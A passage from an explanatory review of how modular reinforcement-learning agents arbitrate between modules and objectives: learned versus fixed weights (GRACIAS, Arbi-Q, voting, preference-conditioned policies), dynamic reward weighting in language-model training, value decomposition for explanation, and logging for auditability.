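Gupta and colleagues tested GRACIAS on a version of the rabbit world, the driving task Racetrack, and the Atari game Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes. They compared it with Arbi-Q, GM-Q (which adds up the values of Q-learning modules), and a single deep Q-learner without modules. They trained each agent five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

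The first experiments gave the modules mismatched rewards, a setting deliberately chosen to be hard for GM-Q. GRACIAS reached a good policy in all three tasks and learned faster than the other methods. The single learner eventually caught up, but GM-Q and Arbi-Q settled on worse policies. In the rabbit world, the food module's rewards were much larger than the predator module's, so the GM-Q rabbit paid too little attention to the predator and soon died.

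Gupta and colleagues also trained the agents in the rabbit world with five different reward scales. GM-Q was unstable and scored lower on many of them, while GRACIAS handled even highly skewed scales. In another test, they gave GRACIAS one pre-trained module, which the single learner cannot use. GRACIAS learned faster with it than without it.

To give GM-Q a fairer chance, Gupta and colleagues searched for reward settings that would make it about as good as the single learner. With these rewards, GM-Q did well in the rabbit world and Racetrack, and it learned slightly faster than GRACIAS at first because it had no weights to work out. In Qbert it never learned a good policy, even after prolonged training. The researchers believe this is because each module's importance in Qbert depends on the state, so no fixed weights would work throughout the game.

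Gupta and colleagues' Qbert result is the most direct evidence for their position, but it has other possible explanations. They define rewards under which GM-Q fails as not comparable, so the Qbert setting may only have been the best that the search found. GM-Q also uses Q-learning, which Russell and Zimdars had shown to spoil an equal-weight sum even when the scales match. A sum of Sarsa modules might have played better, but Gupta and colleagues did not test one. GRACIAS may have succeeded because its weights adapt to the state, because they correct for the illusion of control, or for both reasons.

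In Qbert, each module receives the whole screen, as the single learner does, so the modules don't reduce the size of the problem. GRACIAS still learned faster than the single learner and ended up playing about as well. Gupta and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the modules' separate rewards, which show more clearly which action helped with which subtask.

The rabbit world gives much weaker support to learned weights. Gupta and colleagues remark that a single scaling might work equally well there. The predator module gives the same value to every move that doesn't lead to immediate death, and the best policy always picks one of those moves, so the food module only has to break the tie. Suppose the predator module gives 0 to each of three safe moves and −1 to the deadly one, and the food module's values range from 0 to 1. If the predator module has a weight of 1, any positive weight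 below 1 for the food module produces the right behaviour in every state. A designer could set such a weight by hand or rank the predator module first.

### Two accounts of how well Arbi-Q works

The two papers disagree about Arbi-Q. Simpkins and Isbell present it as a match for the equal-weight sum, while Gupta and colleagues found it slow and inferior. Their experiments differed in several ways:

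| | Simpkins and Isbell | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arbi-Q's final score | Similar to GM-Sarsa's | Suboptimal in all three tasks |
| Arbi-Q's learning speed | No comparison with GM-Sarsa | Much slower than the other methods |
| Storage of values | Tables | Neural networks |
| When the wolf catches the rabbit | It reappears elsewhere and carries on | It dies |
| Measure of success | Average score per step | Average reward per episode |

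The papers don't contradict each other on speed. Gupta and colleagues point out that Simpkins and Isbell's graphs for GM-Sarsa and Arbi-Q have different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q took orders of magnitude longer. Simpkins and Isbell don't explain why. Table size may be part of the reason. Each module has 2,500 Q-values and updates one at every step, so the agent could in principle update them all in 2,500 steps. Arbi-Q's arbitrator has 31,250 values and also updates one per step, so it needs at least 12.5 times as long. It then has to revise many of them as the modules improve.

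The difference in final scores may come from differences between the two versions of the rabbit world. In Simpkins and Isbell's version, the rabbit loses half a point when it is caught and then carries on, so giving control to the food module at the wrong moment does little damage. In the later version, the predator follows the rabbit almost everywhere and a mistake can be fatal. An arbitrator that can only select one module has no good choice there, because it must ignore either the predator or the food. If this explanation is right, Arbi-Q works when the modules can take turns and fails when a single move has to serve two goals.

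### Blending actions when there are no Q-values

GRACIAS needs a Q-value for every action, but a finished module may not supply one. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows modules that are trained skills whose original reward is unknown and which output only action probabilities. There are no values to add up or rescale, so the designer has to judge each skill by its results or train an arbitrator to do so. The paper's learned arbitrator either selects one module at each step (the hard form) or takes a weighted average of the modules' preferences (the soft form).

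Robots often use the soft form because their actions are continuous quantities, such as the force at a joint, which the arbitrator can average directly. *RPG* (2026) describes a controller for humanoid fighting robots that combines several expert policies, each trained separately and then frozen. Another network learns two weights for each expert, one for the upper limbs and one for the lower, so the robot can follow one expert with its arms and another with its legs. This network's reward puts more emphasis on smooth and stable movement than the experts' rewards do.

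Averaging can still make two sensible actions cancel out, like the rabbit's north and south. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent with a partial remedy. Its four controllers stabilise the agent, avoid threats, approach targets and explore. Each controller *j* learns to output a priority p_j along with its proposed movement, and the arbitrator converts the priorities into weights:

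w_j = exp(p_j) / Σ_k exp(p_k)

If the avoiding controller has a priority of 2 and the others have 0, it receives 71 per cent of the weight, rising to 95 per cent at a priority of 4. Training also penalises the agent for spreading its weights evenly, which encourages it to rely on a few controllers at a time. The agent therefore learns to come close to selecting a single controller, though it can still blend several.

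### Comparing policies by their predicted results

An arbitrator can also choose between modules without relying on their value estimates, by predicting what each module would do and judging the outcome itself. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to six policies trained by different algorithms. All six pursue whatever goal the user specifies, such as a particular arrangement of cubes. Their values are not comparable, because one algorithm estimates future reward, another estimates a kind of distance, and one learns no values.

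The arbitrator relies on two components trained on recorded data. A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a *value function* rates how close a state is to the goal. From the current state, the arbitrator simulates each policy for *k* steps, where *k* is 1, 5 or 10 depending on the type of task. The score of policy *i* is the highest value among the states that it is predicted to reach:

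S_i(s, g) = max over h = 1, …, k of V(ŝ_h, g)

Here *g* is the goal and ŝ_h is the predicted state after *h* steps. The agent follows the policy with the highest score for *k* real steps and then repeats the comparison. The instruction to follow the highest score is hand-written, but the scores come from the arbitrator's own trained networks, so the rule as a whole is learned. The policies stay frozen throughout.

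Quan and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets of simulated tasks, which involved mazes, moving cubes, arranging objects in a scene and button puzzles. It succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 44 per cent for the best single policy on each dataset and 39 per cent for switching between policies at random. The difference from the best single policy was statistically significant on 13 datasets. The method did better on 12 of these and worse on one, which involved three cubes, where it succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts against 5 per cent for the best policy.

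The two-cube tasks show how much the right choice of policy can vary with the state. The best single policy succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts and another in only 5 per cent, so a designer who looked only at average success would have discarded the weaker one. The arbitrator reached 69 per cent, switching policies about 38 times per attempt. In one example, it used the weaker policy to move the gripper to the next cube and the stronger one to grasp and place it. Picking the best single policy for each attempt in hindsight would have reached only 57 per cent, so part of the gain must come from combining policies within an attempt.

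Quan and colleagues also tested what happens when each policy's own value function rates its predicted future. They used only three policies, whose value functions had all learned to estimate the same quantity from the same rewards. The agent still did 4 percentage points worse than the best of the three policies, whereas a shared value function did 11 points better than that policy. The arbitrator kept following whichever policy had the highest estimate. In one maze, it kept choosing a policy that succeeds 19 per cent of the time over one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Matching the modules' reward scales by hand would not have prevented this, because the rewards already matched and the errors were in the value estimates.

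The shared scale still depends on a human choice. Quan and colleagues built two kinds of value function and picked one for each type of task. One kind treats progress as a distance, which works well in mazes but poorly in the button puzzles, because each press also changes the neighbouring buttons and a state that looks close to the goal may be many presses away. Swapping the two kinds lowered average success by about 20 points, more than the gain over the best single policy.

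A learned score does not always beat a simple rule, either. In one of the mazes, random switching succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 per cent for the arbitrator. A hand-written rule that switched to another random policy whenever the agent got stuck succeeded in 94 to 99 per cent. The arbitrator could keep choosing a policy that made no progress, and Quan and colleagues suggest adding the rule to their method for such tasks. On the cube and scene tasks, however, the rule did far worse than the arbitrator wherever the arbitrator made large gains.

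All six policies share one goal, so the arbitrator only has to predict which will make the most progress towards it. The rabbit's modules have different goals. To use the same method, the rabbit would need a value function that could compare being fed but close to the wolf with being safe but hungry. Learning that comparison would require a global reward. The value function would also have to represent the rabbit, the food and the wolf together, as a single learner does.

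## What each choice costs when conditions change

Four kinds of change can make a finished arbitrator work poorly: a module is added or replaced, a module's reward scale shifts, the agent's surroundings change, or its users' priorities change. With a static rule, a person usually has to notice the change and edit the rule. A learned rule can sometimes adjust without an edit, but only if it is still being trained.

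| Change | What a static rule needs | What a learned rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| New module | A check of the weights or priorities | New experience, plus a new global reward if the module brings a new goal |
| New reward scale | A new weight, if the rule compares Q-values | New experience, if the rule compares Q-values |
| New surroundings | New thresholds or weights, if the old ones no longer work | New experience |
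| New priorities | New weights or a new order | A new global reward, then new experience |

### New modules and new scales

A change in the scale of one module's Q-values is the easiest change to fix. In a weighted sum, the designer only has to adjust that module's weight. Arbi-Q needs no fix, because it never compares Q-values across modules. GRACIAS does compare them, so it has to learn new weights. If the designer has already frozen its weights, they will be as wrong as hand-written weights that nobody has adjusted.

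A new module for an old goal can cause more trouble, because it may behave differently. Suppose the new wolf module makes the rabbit flee in a straight line, which often leaves it trapped in a corner. Arbi-Q's estimates describe the old module, so the rabbit will keep following the new one into corners until enough captures lower those estimates. Under the hand-written two-square rule, the rabbit would keep following the new module until someone intervened, so learning has a clear advantage here.

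Adding a module with a new goal requires more work. If a designer gives the rabbit a mate module and the arbitrator also tracks the mate's position, Arbi-Q's table grows from 31,250 entries to 1,171,875. Even a fully trained arbitrator would have no incentive to seek a mate, because Simpkins and Isbell's global reward gives 0.5 for finding one, the same as for any other safe step without food. The designer has to add a reward for mating and decide how large it should be relative to the reward for food.

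### The numbers in the global reward

Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that the global reward sets the trade-offs between modules, and remark that "perhaps food is more important to some bunnies." They consider writing this reward a small burden, although they admit that it isn't obvious how to do it. They suggest that the designer ask why the agent pursues each goal (the rabbit eats and avoids the wolf to live longer), or think of the reward as the score in a video game. Neither rule of thumb gives exact numbers, and small differences in the numbers can reverse what the agent learns.

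Suppose the rabbit is one step south of its food. If the food module takes control, the rabbit eats on the first step and the wolf catches it on the second. If the wolf module takes control, the rabbit spends both steps safe but hungry. One designer uses Simpkins and Isbell's reward, in which a capture is worth 0. Another uses the same reward but makes a capture worth −0.1. Counting only these two steps, with a discount factor of 0.9, the arbitrator learns these values:

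| Module in control | Capture worth 0 | Capture worth −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | 1.0 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.00 | 1.0 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.91 |
| Wolf module | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 |

The first rabbit goes for the food and gets caught, while the second flees. Both rabbits have the same modules and the same learning algorithm, and both arbitrators have learned perfectly. The first designer may not have meant to teach the rabbit to accept certain capture for a meal, since 0 looks like a natural score for failure.

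Learning therefore moves the hand-written part of arbitration from the rule to the reward. That can still be worthwhile, because a designer may find it easier to set a reward by judging how bad an outcome such as capture is than to write a rule for behaviour by working out how near the wolf can safely come.

Designers can also collect comparisons instead of inventing reward values. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a reward model on examples that each contain two stretches of behaviour, a set of weights for the objectives, and a verdict on which stretch is better under those weights. Nobody then has to decide that a safe step is worth 0.5. But designers still need a source for the verdicts, and someone must choose the weights that the finished agent takes as input.

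### When the surroundings change

A reward based on outcomes can stay valid after a change that breaks a rule based on behaviour. Suppose the wolf starts moving two squares at a time. The two-square rule now reacts too late, and the wolf keeps catching the rabbit until someone raises the threshold. The global reward doesn't need editing, because a capture is as bad as before. An arbitrator that is still learning can discover the right distance, though the wolf will catch the rabbit some of the time before it does.

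The agent may take a long time to adapt, however. The proof that GRACIAS settles requires learning rates that shrink towards zero. With a rate of 1/*t*, an estimate is in effect the average of everything observed so far. If the wolf speeds up after a million updates, the estimate needs another million to move halfway to its new value. A constant rate lets the agent adapt faster, but the proof no longer applies and random errors never disappear completely.

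An agent can also adapt while its arbitration rule stays fixed. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated an agent with four bodily needs, each with a level to maintain. All four levels start at 0.5, have a target of 5, and fall by 0.004 per step. The agent moves around a grid, and each square raises the levels by the amounts of the four resources found there. Each resource is concentrated in a different place, so the agent can't satisfy every need by staying put. It has a single life of 30,000 steps and has to learn while its levels fall.

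Dulberg and colleagues compared two agents that had to keep the levels of four needs near their targets. The modular agent had one Q-learning module per need. It added the modules' action values with equal weight and chose the action with the highest total. The other agent was a single network with the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million, and received one reward for all four needs. Each agent was run 50 times, and halfway through each run the fourth level was fixed at 20, a value neither agent had met before. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady. Under the single network, they drifted from their targets and did not clearly recover.

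The modular agent also needed very little deliberate exploration. With 1 per cent random moves from the start, it did at least as well as the best single networks did after much longer periods of random movement. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module provides exploration for the others, because when one need determines where the agent goes, the other modules learn about places they would not have led it to.

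The reward formula helps explain how a fixed sum could adapt. Each module's reward is the amount by which its squared distance from the target falls. A gain of 0.1 therefore earns a reward of 0.89 for a module that is 4.5 short, but only 0.19 for one that is 1 short. Urgent needs tend to produce larger Q-values, so they count for more in the sum without any change in the weights. The modules also kept learning. Once the fourth level stopped moving, its module received a reward of 0 for every action, so its preference for some actions over others gradually weakened.

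The reward formula may also have put the single network at a disadvantage. The network's reward was the reduction in the square root of the summed fourth powers of the four distances. If one need is 1 short of its target and the others are on target, a gain of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.19. With the fourth level stuck 15 above its target, the same gain gives less than 0.001. The change therefore cut the single network's reward for meeting this need about 250-fold, but left the size of the modules' rewards the same. With a different combined reward, the change might have disrupted the single network less.

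A later journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents were robust in various changing environments and coped well as the number of needs increased. It attributes this to the exploration that comes from having several modules and to their more efficient representation of the task.

These results count against the claim that an agent can adapt only if its arbitration rule is learned. They don't show that a fixed sum adapts better than a learned rule, because Dulberg and colleagues didn't test a learned rule in the 2022 experiments, though they suggest a reinforcement learner that reweights the needs as future work. The test also suited the sum, since all four modules used the same formula, units and target. It didn't include a change in priorities, such as an owner deciding that one need matters more than the others.

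### Letting users vote on the weights

*Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) argues for an explicit rule because people's priorities can change from one minute to the next. Its example is a traffic light at the crossing of two one-way roads. If the light is rewarded for minimising the number of stops, because stopping and starting causes emissions, it learns to leave one road on green for ever. This keeps the number of stops low because cars on the other road stop once and never move again. Drivers stuck at the red light would soon care less about emissions and more about waiting times, but a controller trained on a fixed reward cannot take this into account.

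Korecki and colleagues also object to having the controller learn people's preferences in advance, because it would learn the preferences people had during training and might not cope if those shifted a lot. They instead train a separate Q-learning module for each objective and combine the modules with an explicit voting rule when the system is in use. Every five seconds, the controller polls approaching drivers, who each vote for fewer stops or shorter waits. It converts each module's Q-values into positive numbers that sum to 1, multiplies them by that objective's share of the vote, and adds the results for each action.

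In an invented example, the stops module gives 0.9 to keeping the current light and 0.1 to switching, while the waiting module gives 0.2 and 0.8. If six of ten drivers vote for fewer stops and four for shorter waits, keeping the light scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 and switching scores 0.38, so the light stays the same. If two of those six change their votes, keeping scores 0.48 and switching 0.52, so the light switches. The priorities have changed within five seconds, without any edit or retraining. The rule is still static because the votes are only an input to it.

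Korecki and colleagues tested six levels of traffic for 100 simulated hours each. When each module ran alone, the stops module never switched the light and the waiting module switched it constantly. Voting did well on both measures, though the specialist module did better on each. Weights proportional to the votes generally worked better than giving all the weight to the majority's choice. The researchers also trained single networks on hand-written combinations of the two objectives. A network trained on the product of the two measures beat proportional voting in light traffic, but voting balanced the objectives better in heavy traffic.

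The experiment did not include the kind of shift that motivates the design. In every run, half the drivers preferred each objective and no driver changed preference, so only the mix of drivers at the junction varied. The designer can add an objective by training one new module and putting it on the ballot, without retraining the others. But Korecki and colleagues tried only two objectives, and they warn that with three or more, drivers might gain by misreporting what they want.

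The conversion to numbers between 0 and 1 does not fully solve the problem of scale either, because a module with rewards on a larger scale would still cast more decisive votes. The conversion uses the softmax function, which turns Q-values of 1.0 and 0.6 into 0.60 and 0.40. If the module's rewards were ten times larger, the Q-values would be 10 and 6, and the function would turn them into 0.98 and 0.02.

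### Priorities as an input

When modules learn by Sarsa, changing a weight makes their Q-values outdated until they relearn them. Abels and colleagues addressed this in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by training a single network that takes the weights as an input along with the state and outputs one Q-value per objective for every action. The network can thus learn in advance how the agent will behave under many different priorities. Its outputs serve the same purpose as the Q-values of separate modules.

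As the survey *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) explains, the weights change at random from time to time during training. For each stored experience that the network learns from, the algorithm computes the reward under the current weights and some earlier ones. The earlier weights help the network keep what it has learned about past priorities.

Researchers have since applied the idea to larger tasks. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses it to balance safety, time and energy in driving lorries. *PCHC* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots. It keeps the reward for the basic task separate from the adjustable weights, so users can change the trade-off between the other objectives while training still enforces the basic task.

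But an agent that accepts weights may not follow them. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether raising an objective's weight increases the reward the agent collects for it. They trained agents on three games, chose the best of 30 training runs for each method and game, and tried 30 sets of weights. They measured the rank correlation between weight and reward, which is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher reward, 0 if there is no such relationship, and −1 if a higher weight always brings a lower reward.

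In Tetris, the correlations for the three objectives were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70. In one demonstration, the researchers changed the weights halfway through a game to reward only the rotation of pieces, and after a short lag the agent rotated them much more often. Results in the other games were weaker. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for the objective concerning death but −0.16 for food and −0.66 for an objective concerning corpses, so raising the corpse weight tended to have the opposite of the intended effect. In a multiplayer battle game, the weight for towers had almost no effect (a correlation of 0.06). de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect problems in the reward design, the training or the games themselves.

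The usual scores can hide such failures. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) reports two of these scores. *Hypervolume* measures the quality and range of the trade-offs that an agent achieves, and *expected utility* measures how well the best of those trade-offs would serve users with different priorities. Neither measures whether the agent produces the trade-off a user asks for. In the battle game, an ordinary agent that ignored the weights scored higher on hypervolume (1.33) than the agent that used them (0.37). The ordinary agent also tended to reach better results overall, so the ability to change priorities can reduce performance.

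Training methods can also narrow the range of priorities an agent learns. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a technique that replaces the priority weights requested during an episode with the trade-off the agent achieved. A simulated hopping robot that falls over after a few dozen steps achieves much the same trade-off whatever weights were requested. Over repeated episodes, the network trains on a small cluster of priorities instead of the full range, so its behavior is unreliable when a user later asks for priorities outside that cluster.

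A designer can also train a second network to set the weights. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for a four-legged robot that carries loose, stacked boxes over slopes and steps. Moving briskly may topple the boxes, but moving cautiously may leave the robot unable to get over an obstacle. The researchers first trained a policy with random weights for movement and for the payload, held constant within each episode. They then froze that policy and trained a *weight adjuster*, which chooses the weights during the journey from measurements of the robot's own motion and posture, without any sensor that observes the boxes.

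On eight tasks with a real robot, the policy with adjustable weights had a mean success rate of 85 per cent, compared with 67.5 per cent for a policy trained with fixed weights. Some of that gain may come from other differences in training. The adjustable policy trained on eight graphics processors instead of four, with twice as many simulated robots, and the adjuster then needed its own training on another four processors. Training also differed between the two versions in how it treated dropped boxes and made the terrain harder.

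The weight adjuster's hand-written reward has six terms with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for keeping to the commanded speed and 2.0 for keeping the lower box centred. An owner who starts carrying more fragile goods would have to change these numbers and retrain the adjuster, or switch it off and manually set the weights it controls. Either way, the underlying policy could stay as it is.

### Weights that change while a language model trains

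Researchers have also compared fixed and changing reward weights for language models with several objectives. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematical problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They changed the weights during training because a model may learn to be brief quickly but need much longer to become accurate. Users can't adjust these weights in the finished model, so the method doesn't help when people's priorities change later.

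The more flexible method calculates at each step how the model's parameters should change to improve each objective. An objective gains weight if its calculated change is large and would also help the other objectives. When all three weights started at one third, the weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, trained with the GRPO algorithm. Each figure is an average over the versions of the model that offered the best trade-offs.

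| Reward weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing during training | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The changing weights shortened answers by at least a fifth without reducing accuracy. With a second training algorithm, REINFORCE, they improved all three measures. With a third, RLOO, answers were shorter and clearer, but accuracy was 82 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the best fixed weights. On average, the changing weights reached their best trade-offs about six training steps sooner than fixed weights, which took about 70.

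However, other training settings seem to matter about as much as the changing weights. Lu and colleagues also tested fixed weights with GRPO in a separate experiment that used a different learning-rate schedule and different limits on the size of each update. The fixed weights favouring brevity and clarity gave 83.7 per cent accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost the same as the changing weights in the table.

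That separate experiment tested a method that keeps the designer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. The number is higher when the model has just reached a new best trade-off. The results were mixed. With GRPO and equal weights, for instance, clarity rose from 0.935 to 0.955 but accuracy fell from 83.2 to 82.5 per cent.

Neither method helped much with two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which consistently became less accurate as their answers got shorter. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models may lack the capacity to improve on every objective at once. They leave it to future research to determine which objective should come first in that case.

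## What people can understand and check

People who want an arbitrator to be transparent may want to read its rule, predict the agent's next action, trace a past decision to the module behind it, or prove that the agent will never do a certain thing. An arbitrator can do well on some of these and badly on others. The table compares an equal-weight sum, the hand-written two-square rule, a learned selector such as Arbi-Q, and learned weights such as those in GRACIAS.

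| | Fixed sum | Fixed priority | Learned selector | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rule | Yes | Yes | Only if it is very small | Rarely |
| Predict the action | Only with every module's Q-values | Often, from the state alone | By running the arbitrator and the chosen module | By running the arbitrator and every module |
| Trace a past decision | To each module's share of the total | To one module | To one module, with a log | To each module's share, with a log |
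| Prove that something never happens | Easy for the rule alone | Easy for the rule alone | Possible for a table, by checking every state | Hard for a large network |

The sum takes one line to write, but its choices are harder to predict than those of the two-square rule. Under the two-square rule, a person who sees the wolf next to the rabbit knows the wolf module is in control and can guess that the rabbit is about to run away. To predict what the sum will choose, they need eight Q-values, one for each combination of module and move.

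An action is easiest to trace when one module has full control. When the summed scores send the rabbit east from the edge of the grid, no single module accounts for the move, because neither ranks East first. The designer can say only that the food module contributed 0.7 to East's total and the wolf module 0.6.

Proofs about a hand-written rule are easy but don't cover much. Under the two-square rule, the food module never has control when the wolf is adjacent, whatever the modules have learned, but whether the rabbit escapes still depends on the wolf module's choices and how the wolf moves. For Arbi-Q, a program could test the same property by checking all 15,625 states in the table. A neural network may have far too many possible inputs for that. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) note in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* that verifying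 neural networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### Readable rules with unreadable inputs

Anyone can check that 0.7 and 0.6 make 1.3, but the sum doesn't show why the wolf module gives East a value of 0.6. The module learned that value in training, and larger agents compute such values with a neural network that has thousands or millions of parameters. If the wolf module had wrongly learned a value of 0.9 for North, the total for North would be 1.9 and the rabbit would walk towards the wolf, even though the arbitration rule had worked as written.

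Trained values can be wrong in ways that are obvious on inspection. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. One part of its reward was a penalty for crashing, so the predicted total for that part should never have been above zero. Yet after the agent had learned to land, the predictions wavered around zero, sometimes rising above it. Constraining them to stay negative made them easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings.

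### Splitting a value into its parts

MacGlashan and colleagues found this error through *value decomposition*, which keeps a separate value estimate for each part of the reward while the agent acts on their weighted sum. Russell and Zimdars's agent has the same structure. Later researchers used value decomposition to explain individual choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method, the *reward difference explanation*, which compares two actions by taking the difference between their Q-values for each type of reward. For the rabbit, choosing East over North lowers the food module's Q-value by 0.3 and raises the wolf module's by 0.6.

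A robot that sets the force at each joint has infinitely many actions, so comparing them in pairs is impractical. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore introduced *reward influence*, which measures how much each part of the reward affects the chosen action. Ideally, a designer would train a second agent without that part and see how differently it acted. To avoid this expense, they calculate

I_i(s) = ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

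where *a* is the action the agent prefers in state *s*, Q is the total value, and Q₋ᵢ is the total without part *i*. The symbol ∇ stands for the slope of the value as the action changes, and the bars give the size of the difference. Because the total is a weighted sum, the difference is just the slope of part *i* multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a driverless car is choosing its speed. At the speed it prefers, going slightly faster would raise the value for punctuality at a rate of 4 and lower the values for safety and fuel at rates of 3 and 1. Dividing each rate by their total of 8 gives punctuality 50 per cent of the influence, safety 37.5 per cent and fuel 12.5 per cent. A part whose value is large but the same at every speed has no influence.

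The measure captures how strongly each part pulls on the action, not how close the action is to the one that part rates highest. In the example, the pull towards a higher speed equals the two pulls towards a lower speed combined. The opposing pulls always balance where the total value peaks between the slowest and fastest speeds. With only two parts, each would therefore have half the influence at such a peak, even if the car's speed was close to the speed one part rates highest and far from the speed the other does.

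MacGlashan and colleagues used reward influence to diagnose a design fault in a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot's predicted forward reward was close to zero. A robot that moves at random falls much more often than it walks, so the robot had learned to stand still. The researchers cut the initial weight of the falling penalty to 0.01 and raised it to 1 over the course of training. In ten runs, the robot made more progress during the first 200,000 training updates than with a constant weight. The change sped up learning, but the robot would eventually have learned to walk well without it.

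Comparing predictions with actual rewards exposed a different fault in the spacecraft task. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations didn't change in the meantime, so the agent couldn't predict when the reward would arrive. Adding a timer to the observations made the predictions much more accurate.

Learning several values is harder than learning one. MacGlashan and colleagues' simplest version performed worse than the standard algorithm over eight tasks, and it matched the standard scores only after they changed how it trained. The separate values can also become outdated when a designer changes the weights, as the Q-values of Sarsa modules can.

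Value decomposition has since become a common tool. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits values by when the agent expects each reward. This method would split the food module's value of 0.62 for a step towards food three moves away into −0.10 for the first step, −0.09 for the second and 0.81 for the meal. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to divide the program code for a reward into meaningful parts, so that users can see a Q-value for each. *Strategy Masking* (2025) lets designers change the agent's behaviour after training by adjusting the weight of each part. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists reward decomposition among the main ways to explain reinforcement learning agents.

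### Logging a learned arbitrator

A program can record what a learned arbitrator does at every step, even if nobody can understand its parameters. For Arbi-Q, the log only has to include the name of the module in control. If the wolf catches the rabbit at step 412 and the food module has been in control since step 409, the designer can start by examining why control went to that module at step 409.

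For GRACIAS, the log has to include the modules' Q-values as well as their weights, because a module with a lower weight can still determine the move if its rewards are larger. Suppose the food module has a weight of 0.9 and the wolf module has a weight of 0.4, but the wolf module's rewards are ten times larger. South then scores 3.2, East 3.03 and North 0.9, so the rabbit moves South, the move the wolf module rates highest.

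A log doesn't show why the arbitrator chose those weights, or what it would do in a state the agent hasn't visited. If the log shows the food module in control every time the wolf was to the east, the arbitrator may have learned to ignore wolves to the east, or the wolf may have been far away each time. To find out, a tester has to place the wolf close by to the east and run the arbitrator.

*Auditability Is Not One Property*, a single-author preprint from September 2026 (Liu), examines what records of this kind can establish. Liu trained neural networks on two small control tasks and recorded every step. The training record for one network contained about 98,000 steps, too many for a person to inspect. A chain of digital fingerprints made later changes detectable, and the checking program rejected a copy of a record in which Liu had altered one reward. Replaying the recorded actions in the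 simulator confirmed that they led to the recorded results. However, these checks don't prove that the recording program accurately recorded what happened, or explain why a network chose an action.

### A traceable rule that did worse than chance

Liu also tested whether a readable rule would work well when every decision could be traced to its source. The two tasks were CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, which requires swinging a two-part arm upwards. In Acrobot, an agent loses a point for each step, up to 500. Liu trained eight networks on each task and turned each network's behaviour into simple rules of the form "in this condition, take this action". Liu defined the conditions by dividing each measurement into four ranges, which gives 256 possible conditions for CartPole and 4,096 for Acrobot.

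A network's rule entered the collection, or *rule bank*, if the network had taken the same action in that condition at least eight times and on at least 70 per cent of its visits. The rule's *confidence* is the percentage of visits on which the network took that action. When rules from different networks disagreed, a hand-written arbitrator followed the one with the highest confidence and recorded which rule and network it had used. In Acrobot, the rules disagreed on 89 per cent of steps.

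The arbitrator did much worse in Acrobot than one that picked among the matching rules at random. This happened because Liu's rule bank included the less probable actions that the networks often took during training, whereas in the tests they always took their most probable action. Liu then rebuilt the bank from each network's most probable actions and repeated the test. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes, where −500 is the worst possible.

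| Arbitration rule in Acrobot | Original rule bank | Rebuilt rule bank |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the highest confidence | −443 | −142 |
| Choose a matching rule at random | −187 | −234 |

The repair left the arbitration rule unchanged, and a reader could have traced each decision equally well before and after it. The fault was in the confidence measure, which showed how consistently a network chose an action rather than whether the action worked. For example, if one network pushed left on 95 per cent of its visits to a condition and another pushed right on 75 per cent, the arbitrator would push left.

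Reading the rules also did little to help predict the networks' behaviour. In CartPole, the rules from two of the networks agreed in all 77 conditions they had in common, but on 10,000 new states the networks chose the same action only 51.4 per cent of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would match. Liu suggests that the four ranges may have been too coarse, so that one condition covered states in which the networks behaved differently.

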